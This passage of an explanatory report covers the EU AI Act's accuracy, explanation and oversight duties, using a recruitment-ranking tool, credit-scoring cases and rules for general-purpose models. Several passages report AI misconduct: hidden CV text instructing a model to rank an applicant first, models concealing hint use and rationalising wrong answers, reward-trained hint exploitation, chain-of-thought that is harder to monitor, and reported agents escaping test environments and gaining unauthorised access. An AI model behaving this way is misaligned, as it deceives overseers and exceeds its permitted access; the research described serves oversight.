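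Ranking people by their suitability for a job is profiling, so the company would very probably fail if it argued that its tool only does preparatory work because a recruiter chooses whom to interview. The argument would be stronger for a tool that only translated applications into English.

To test the tool, the company takes 200 old applications and asks experienced recruiters to mark the suitable ones. They mark 20. The company now needs to decide what counts as a correct answer.

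The reference for the ranking is the recruiters' judgement. This is weaker than a fact such as a date of birth, because other recruiters might choose differently. If these recruiters undervalued applicants with foreign degrees, a tool that did the same would score as highly accurate.

An application has no single correct summary, so the company has to choose between imperfect ways to measure the tool's accuracy. It could ask a recruiter to write a summary and count how many of the tool's words also appear there. It could list the facts that matter for the job and check whether the tool's summary includes them. Or it could split the tool's summary into separate claims and check each one against the application. The last method detects claims the tool invented, but it counts a claim as correct even if it repeats an applicant's lie. It also works badly for phrases such as "strong leadership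 experience", on which two careful readers may disagree.

Each summary contains ten claims, for a total of 2,000. Twenty claims, each in a different summary, are not supported by the job application. Suppose the model makes one more mistake and, in an unsuitable applicant's summary, replaces her interest in sailing with a false claim that she is a certified accountant. Because of this claim, the tool moves her from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

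| Metric the company could declare | Before the mistake | After the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the application supports | 99.0% | 98.95% |
| Summaries with no unsupported claims | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Important facts included in the summaries | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Words in her summary that match the recruiter's | 80% | 80% |
| Pairs in which the suitable applicant ranks higher | 90.0% | 89.4% |
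| Suitable applicants in the top 20 | 80% | 75% |

The first two rows describe the same errors, counted differently. A company can advertise 99% accuracy by counting claims, even though one in ten of its summaries contains something false.

The next two metrics do not detect the fabrication at all. The important facts are still there, and neither "sailing" nor "certified accountant" appears in the recruiter's summary. If the recruiter had written "not a certified accountant", the word-matching score would rise because two more words would match.

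The fifth metric compares every suitable applicant with every unsuitable one, which gives 3,600 pairs (20 × 180). The false certificate ranks one unsuitable applicant above all 20 suitable ones, so it puts at most 20 pairs in the wrong order. This metric is equivalent to the "area under the ROC curve", which Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), uses in a guide to the accuracy duty. The guide's example is a system that detects false reports. A score of 1 means the system separates true reports from false ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it cannot tell them apart.

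Only the last row shows the harm clearly. The false certificate pushes a suitable person from 20th place to 21st, and she misses the interview. But this metric can also miss a false summary. If the model invents a certificate for someone the recruiters had already marked as suitable, the ranking scores stay the same or improve.

The Act lets the company choose among these metrics, as long as the ones it declares are "relevant". AESIA's guide advises providers to choose metrics that fit the system's purpose and help reduce the risks they have identified. A company that has identified invented qualifications as a risk would go against this advice if it declared only the word-matching score. However, the guide is not binding, and AESIA offers it as help until harmonised standards are available.

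A useful declaration would give several figures and describe the test. For example, it could state that 10% of summaries contained an unsupported claim in a test on 200 applications for accounting jobs. It should also state that, with a sample of this size, the true rate for similar applications could plausibly be from about 6% to 15%. The hospital could then check the certificates of everyone on the shortlist. This would expose the false accountant, but it would help the person in 21st place only if the hospital then filled the free interview slot from the ranking.

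The resilience duty covers different problems. The tool might read straight across a two-column CV and attach one job's dates to another, so the company could have it send badly formatted documents to a person. An applicant might also hide white text instructing the model to rank her first. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires protection against this kind of manipulation.

Monitoring is hard because recruiters mostly open the applications at the top of the list. They will notice a certificate that the model invented for a shortlisted applicant, but not one that it left out of a rejected applicant's summary. To find both kinds of error, the company would need the hospital to check a random sample of rejected applications too. The company must assess the system again if the developer updates the rented model in a way that affects compliance and that the company did not plan for in its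 original assessment.

### The missing standard for accuracy

The EU intended technical standards to help providers work out what "appropriate" means. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for these standards, including accuracy and robustness. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Companies may use other methods, but they must then show that these are good enough.

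The standards are late. Slides published by the Council of the EU show that the Commission moved the deadline from April 2025 to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were originally due to begin. In a newsletter post, Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the need for a very large and diverse committee to agree, and legal requirements that existing international standards do not cover.

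In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced emergency measures, under which a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts with the aim of making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several members of the responsible committee warned that this could undermine consensus. Their objection matters because the standards will in practice decide what much of the law requires. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

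By October 2026 one standard, EN 18286, had completed the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the Act, and the policy database Digital Policy Alert records its citation in the Official Journal on 14 October. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. It can help the software company assign responsibility for testing, but it does not specify how many invented qualifications are acceptable.

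The accuracy standard is much further behind. In December 2025, AESIA expected a combined standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft), to become the basis for judging both. The committee has since rearranged the series. In July, Luxembourg's official list of major standards, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed Part 2 as covering transparency and included no part on accuracy or robustness. The entry for Part 4 from DIN, the German standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows that a separate project on accuracy began on 4 August 2026.

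Even a finished standard may not set a numerical accuracy level. The summary of Part 4 in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists terminology, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Such a document can help providers choose and report metrics, but it can hardly set one error rate for both recruitment tools and surgical robots. ISO/IEC 23282, an international standard on evaluating language-processing systems, might be more useful to the software company, but it too was still in development in July.

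### The new timetable

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. The EU signed it on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules were due to start. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the Annex I rules start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

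The Commission had proposed that the rules start once it confirmed that enough standards and other support were available, and by a final date at the latest. The adopted law has only fixed dates. If the accuracy standard is not ready by December 2027, providers of recruitment tools will have to comply without it, unless the EU postpones the rules again.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The software company could therefore launch its tool in November 2027 and avoid the accuracy duty for some time. This gives it a reason to delay major improvements, although a tool that depends on a rented language model may be hard to leave unchanged for long.

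### Too vague or too demanding

One objection to Article 15 is that a company cannot break a rule that requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The company chooses its own metrics and thresholds, judges the results and signs its own declaration. If it decides that false claims in 10% of its software's summaries are appropriate, an authority has no official figure to cite against it.

Defenders of the Act can answer, like NIST, that one limit would not suit every use. They can also point out that EU product law has long combined broad legal duties with detailed technical standards. Parts of the duty are also specific enough to enforce now. An authority can check whether the company defined its thresholds before the test, whether the instructions include the results, and whether the tool matches the stated results in the hospital. It could also compare the tool with competing products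 to judge whether it falls behind the state of the art.

This answer is convincing for companies that hide or misreport their error rates, but less so for a company that openly declares a high one. An authority could still act against that company, but it would have to argue from general terms such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", and a court might disagree. Until the accuracy standard exists or courts have decided some cases, Article 15 works better as a duty to test and disclose than as a minimum level of accuracy.

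Other critics think the Act is too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the changes in the Omnibus are "more cosmetic than real", and the EU has mainly given itself more time. The EU concedes part of this criticism in the Omnibus's recitals, acknowledging that the late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected.

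The accuracy duty alone is less demanding than this criticism might suggest. It does not require error-free output, and the qualifications "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" allow for the limits of current technology. Small and medium-sized companies may use simplified documentation. The testing is also manageable in the job-application example. If checking a claim against a CV takes half a minute, one person can check all 2,000 in about 17 hours.

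Besides meeting the accuracy requirement, the software company needs a risk management system, data governance, logs, technical documentation, human oversight and a quality management system, which together could be expensive for a small firm. Article 15 adds to the cost because it is vague, so the firm cannot easily tell when it has done enough testing. A large competitor can hire lawyers and statisticians to defend its choice of threshold, while a small firm may have to pay for tests it does not need or risk an authority later finding its testing inadequate.

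## Explanation and human oversight in EU law

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law. In February 2025 the court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

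The AI Act will create a similar right for some decisions that people take with the help of AI. It will also require providers to build high-risk systems that their users can understand and overrule.

### What the credit agency had to explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must provide this information. Dun & Bradstreet told the woman, whom the court calls CK, that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, although the operator had turned her down for poor credit standing.

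An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not given CK enough information. The agency sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that CK already had the information she was entitled to. She sued again, and the court hearing the new case appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose: CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answer.

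The CJEU did not adopt this list in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. CK could have received the whole formula and still not known why she was refused. The GDPR also lets people contest automated decisions, and the court reasoned that they cannot do so properly unless they understand the reasons for them.

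According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how it used them. The court suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two more years.

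The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting was short and easy to read, but it did not explain the refusal. If the Vienna court finds that the agency's real assessment differed from the one it sent to CK, the agency must explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A controller that wants to protect a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore never see the formula, but the authority or court that receives it can compare it with the explanation she was given.

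### When a score counts as a decision

The full right to an explanation depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, but allows them if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

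Credit agencies used to argue that they only calculate scores and leave the decisions to banks. The German agency SCHUFA made this argument to a woman who had been refused a loan. It told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, rejected this defence. It held that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's reading, the agency would have had no duty to share its information about the score, and even if the bank had such a duty, it might not have had the information.

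As the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the outcome depends on that factual finding about how banks behave. An agency whose clients often disregard its scores could still argue that its scores are not decisions. The same uncertainty applies to the hospital that uses software to rank job applicants. The ranking looks very much like a decision about everyone outside the top 20 if recruiters only ever open those 20 applications, but not if they read all 200 and often disagree with the software.

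### Duties to deployers, overseers and affected people

The AI Act's provisions on explanation form a chain from the provider to the deployer to the person affected. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows that the Omnibus left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86 unchanged and mainly changed when they apply.

Under Article 13(1), the provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The hospital needs to know, for example, whether a score of 80 means an applicant has an 80% chance of being suitable or only that she ranks above most others. The instructions must include the declared accuracy and, "where applicable", any features of the system that help to explain its output and any information that helps deployers interpret it. A provider whose system has no such features might therefore leave them out, but it would still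 have to satisfy the general duty in Article 13(1), which is not qualified in this way.

A software company that uses another company's language model may know little about the model. Article 25(4) requires the company to have a written agreement with the model's supplier that specifies the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

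Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A junior recruiter who can technically reorder the list of candidates, but has to justify each change to a manager who trusts the software, arguably lacks the authority the Act requires.

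Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This demand is modest, since no one has to show that overseers actually catch the system's mistakes, and the whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act also does not require a person to approve every output. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can drop this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, even though people can lose their liberty because of a false match in these settings.

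Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation from the deployer. An applicant rejected by a hospital, for example, would ask the hospital, not the software company, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can do so if the hospital based its decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, the decision had legal or similarly significant effects, and she considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital must also tell applicants that it uses such a system; otherwise, few would know to ask for an explanation.

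The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not cover Annex III systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. It also excludes AI in products such as medical devices, because those fall under Annex I. The Annex III entry on creditworthiness exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a customer whom a bank turns away after a fraud alert would probably have no claim. Other EU or national laws may also restrict the right.

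Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. CK would still have to rely on the GDPR, because it covers fully automated credit assessments. The new right matters most where a human makes the final decision using a machine's output, since the GDPR's rule on *solely* automated decisions may not apply there.

### When Article 86 takes effect

The Act's general application date is 2 August 2026. This date covers Article 86, so people have formally had a right to an explanation since then. The Omnibus postponed only particular parts of the Act, including the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14.

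People affected by AI-assisted decisions cannot yet use the right to an explanation in practice. The right covers decisions that rely on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6(2), which classifies these systems as high-risk, has been postponed for them until 2 December 2027. A claimant could argue that the right applies earlier because the heading of Annex III already describes its entries as high-risk. The later date is more convincing, because the heading refers to Article 6(2) and because the claimant's reading would require a hospital, for example, to explain a system before the provider had to give the hospital any information about it.

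Many people will have to wait longer, because the exemption for older systems whose design has not changed significantly covers deployers as well as providers. A bank that still uses an unchanged scoring system from 2025 could therefore refuse a request under Article 86 in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption does not affect the GDPR, so CK's right does not depend on when her credit agency last changed its system.

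### How to explain a credit score

For a system that turns a few facts into a number, a company can produce a truthful explanation quite easily. Suppose a phone operator awards points and accepts customers who score at least 60. The software looks at whether a customer has moved recently and whether she has ever paid a bill late. (The figures are invented.)

| | No late bill | Late bill |
|---|---|---|
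| No recent move | 70 | 58 |
| Recent move | 65 | 45 |

A customer who has moved recently and once paid late scores 45 and does not get a contract. Feature attribution divides the gap between her score and a reference score among the facts about her. If the reference is a customer with neither problem, the gap is 25 points.

The two facts interact, so it is not obvious how many points belong to each. If the move is counted first, it takes 5 points away from the starting 70, and the late bill then takes away another 20. If the late bill is counted first, it takes away 12 and the move takes away 13. A common method averages each fact's effect over all possible orders, which assigns 16 points to the late bill and 9 to the move. Researchers call these averages Shapley values, after the economist Lloyd Shapley.

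The customer may find the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested more useful. Without the late bill she would have scored 65 and passed, but without the move she would still have failed, with a score of 58. She now knows to look for proof that she paid on time.

Attributions also depend on the reference the operator chooses. If the operator compares the customer with people who have paid late but not moved, the gap is 13 points and her move accounts for all of it. Both explanations are arithmetically correct, so an operator that doesn't want to discuss a factor could choose a reference that hides it. Anyone checking such an explanation needs to know what the operator compared the customer with.

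The operator can do this without understanding why the formula works, because it only has to run the software on altered data. Two yes-or-no facts give four combinations, but twenty give more than a million, so companies usually estimate the averages from a sample. The result shows what changed the score, but not whether it was reasonable to penalise people for moving house.

Job applications are harder because an application of 500 words has no fixed list of facts, and deleting words one at a time produces broken sentences that the model may treat oddly. An attribution might show that the word "Lagos" lowered an applicant's score by two points. That would be good evidence that something is wrong, but nobody could give it to her as a reason. Changing a whole fact works better. The software company can replace a foreign degree with an equivalent local one, run the model on the edited application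 several times, since the output may vary, and see whether the applicant's rank changes.

### A language model's account of itself

An easier way to get reasons from a language model is to ask for them. If the hospital's tool ranks an applicant 140th, it can also write that she has "limited experience of public-sector accounting". But this explanation is also generated text, and the reason it gives may not have determined the ranking.

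Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps can influence the answer, but so can parts of the input that the steps do not include.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often this happens. Two models answered multiple-choice questions first without and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. For hints that came with a statement that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access, which an honest account should mention,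 the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

They also trained models on tasks that rewarded choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. The models learned to choose that answer on more than 99% of the prompts. In five of the six training environments, they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases and often argued for the wrong answer instead.

This design works because the researchers planted the cause, so they knew what a faithful account had to include. It also limits the result, because the models could answer many of these questions without writing out their steps. On a task too hard to solve that way, the written steps are more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer. Both models are also old now.

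Evidence from 2026 suggests that newer models offer less protection of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out, its written reasons can omit more of what influenced its answer.

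The rejected applicant may be unable to tell a false explanation from a true one. If the tool marked her down for her foreign degree, a sentence about public-sector accounting would be clear, and she might well find it meaningful. It would still fail the CJEU's test, because it does not describe the principles the software actually applied.

### Translating a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by studying the model's internal activity directly. As a model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the state of the computation at each point. A method from Anthropic turns these activations into sentences.

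In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation's numerical values from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

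When the team used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without its output mentioning this. The team supported such findings with independent methods. In a separate exercise, automated investigators tried to identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the descriptions did better.

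But the training does not directly reward truth or even readability. A description could help the second copy reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a human reader, so the independent checks are essential. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but this does not show that any particular description is right.

Interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into components that people can interpret. It now prioritises safety work that could be useful within 18 months, including monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of the company's monitoring,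 but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

So two of the best-equipped groups cannot yet fully explain why a large model produced a given answer. The hospital is much less able to do so, because it cannot see the activations of a model that its supplier rents from another company. Open models can be examined a little more easily, since Anthropic's researchers have released their code, along with trained translators for several popular models. But a translated activation is still only a lead for an investigator to follow up, and is hardly suitable as an explanation in a rejection letter.

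### Whether explanations make reviewers more careful

Experiments give only limited support for the assumption behind Articles 13 and 14 that people who understand a system's output will notice when it is wrong.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 American clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Sometimes they had help from an ordinary AI model and sometimes from one that was deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The biased models' explanations often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive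 clinician had a chance to notice that something was wrong.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points when they had help.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased AI lowered the clinicians' performance by eleven points, and the explanations recovered only about two of them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Medical training did not protect the clinicians much either, which is a problem for a law that relies on competent overseers. The experiment used short written cases and one type of explanation, and doctors treating real patients might be more careful or more hurried.

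Changing when people see an AI's advice may reduce over-reliance more than an explanation alone. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. The second group followed bad advice less often, although they still followed some of it. Participants tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a provider that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would probably drop those designs.

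The hospital could apply this idea by having recruiters assess a sample of applications before they see the ranking. Recruiters would then notice the software's errors more easily, and their disagreements with the ranking would be useful evidence for the provider. Article 14 allows this measure but does not require it. A provider could instead add a warning about automation bias to the instructions and argue that overseers are now aware of it.

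### Impossible explanations or usable reasons

One can read these rules as demanding the impossible, because the CJEU requires companies to explain the principles "actually applied" and nobody can state them for a large language model that ranks applicants. On this view, the law forces companies to either give up useful tools or make up explanations. The experiments on stated reasoning suggest that making up explanations would be easy, since a model can write a plausible letter to every rejected applicant with almost no effort.

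The other view is that the law requires much less than an account of the mechanism. The court rejected the full formula as an answer and accepted an explanation of how changing someone's data would affect the result. It also cited official guidelines under which the controller need not give a complex explanation of the algorithm. Article 86 requires an explanation only of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The hospital could describe that role precisely by reporting, for instance, that recruiters departed from the software's shortlist in 3 of the last 400 cases. People cannot describe how their own brains work either, yet the law still requires officials and, in the United States, lenders to give reasons for a refusal.

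The second reading fits the texts better, but usable reasons still have to be true. A human recruiter's reasons can also be inaccurate, but a tribunal can question the recruiter and compare the answers with other evidence. The nearest equivalent for software is rerunning it on altered applications. The hospital therefore has to test whether the ranking changes with experience and stays the same when only the name or the country of the degree changes. It cannot just repeat the reasons the model generates, or quote the instruction to "rank by relevant experience" as proof that the model followed it.

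A company can also arrange the work so that the reasons for a decision are known in advance. The language model could extract facts from each application, such as certificates and years of experience, and a written rule could turn these into points. A rejected applicant would then learn that she received no points for a certificate, and could reply that she has one. This may rank people less well than a model that weighs the whole application, because a short rule misses things that a good recruiter would value. Companies will see that as a drawback of the law. But the court has held that a system's complexity does not relieve its user of the duty to explain, so a company that cannot explain a complex system has to use a simpler one for decisions of this kind.

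Enforcement is harder than compliance because an authority cannot recognise a false explanation by reading it. It would have to repeat the hospital's tests on the version of the system in use when the decision went against the applicant. The Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the applicant complains in the seventh month, the deployer may have deleted the logs and the developer may have replaced the model.

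## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The furniture shop and the software company in the earlier examples both rent a language model from a large developer. The AI Act also regulates that developer, through duties that apply regardless of how people later use the model. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models that were already on the market, enforcement starts a year later, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The duties mainly concern documentation and large-scale risks, and none requires a model's output to be accurate.

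The Act treats a model and a chatbot as different things. The model is the trained program that predicts text. The chatbot is a system built around it, with an interface, instructions and perhaps a search tool. A company that makes both, as OpenAI and Google do, has duties for both.

### What every provider must document

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities when they ask. The provider must also give information about the model to companies that want to build it into their own systems. Its two other duties are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training content.

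Annex XI lists the minimum content of the documentation for authorities, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, how the provider trained it, where the data came from, and how much computation and energy the training used. Article 53 also mentions the results of the model's evaluation, but for ordinary models the annex does not specify any tests. A provider could probably comply with a file that reports scores in mathematics and programming but does not mention hallucination.

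Annex XII separately lists the information for other companies, including permitted uses, the maximum length of inputs and outputs, and the technical requirements for connecting the model to other software. The list does not include an error rate, but Article 53 also requires this information to give companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The maker of the recruitment tool could argue that it does not understand the model's limitations unless it knows how often the model invents facts when summarising a document.

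That argument seems sound, and the company could take it to the AI Office, which has opened a complaints channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. But even with a complete answer, the company would need to run its own tests, because a model's error rate changes greatly with the task, as the HalluHard results showed.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Anyone can then test the model, but the parameters do not show which tests the developer ran or what the results were.

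### Additional duties for the most capable models

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 60% of the threshold, and training it on twice as much text would exceed the threshold.

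The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of users.

Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. The documentation must include the evaluation results and the metrics used, but the Act does not prescribe particular metrics or a minimum score.

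The reporting duty could bring some false answers to the AI Office's attention. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm to someone's health. If a chatbot's false information about a medicine put a patient in hospital, the provider might have to report the incident. But the provider would first have to learn of it, and a patient who trusted the answer may never connect it with her illness.

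### Hallucination in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote in a process with nearly 1,000 participants. The final version appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Code also states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

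The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to keeping the documentation that Article 53 requires and passing the relevant parts to companies that build on their models.

The safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), concerns only models with systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four risks:

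- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

Hallucination is not one of them, but it appears in an appendix on possible sources of systemic risk. The appendix lists a model's "tendency to 'hallucinate', to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information", as well as a lack of reliable performance and a lack of appropriate explainability. Signatories must also draw on a separate list of examples, which includes risks from false content. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives hallucination as an example of a tendency that providers must examine.

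However, a source of risk does not by itself count as a risk. Signatories first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, then analyse the nature and sources of each one and decide which are systemic. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, be able to spread at scale, and be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

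False answers about medicines could meet the first two conditions if millions of people use the same chatbot. The third is harder to meet because small and old models also invent facts, so a provider could reasonably conclude that hallucination does not qualify. The AI Office could reply that people rely on the best models because they are so capable, and that large models' fabrications are unusually convincing.

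If a provider does accept that false health information is a systemic risk, it has to define criteria for how much of this risk is acceptable, add a safety margin and hold back the model if the risk is too high. As under NIST's framework, the provider chooses the limit itself, but it has to justify the choice to the AI Office in a report on the model. The report must describe how the provider ran and scored each relevant evaluation and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, though the Office can ask for many more.

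The Code is more specific about hidden reasoning. Signatories must give independent evaluators access to a model's chain of thought, where it has one. The Code also suggests, as a safety measure, removing training data that could lead to "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", the problem Anthropic measured in its experiments with hints. But these measures are meant to help experts detect dangerous behaviour, so they would not give a rejected job applicant an explanation.

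### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect,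 according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

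Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent the companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

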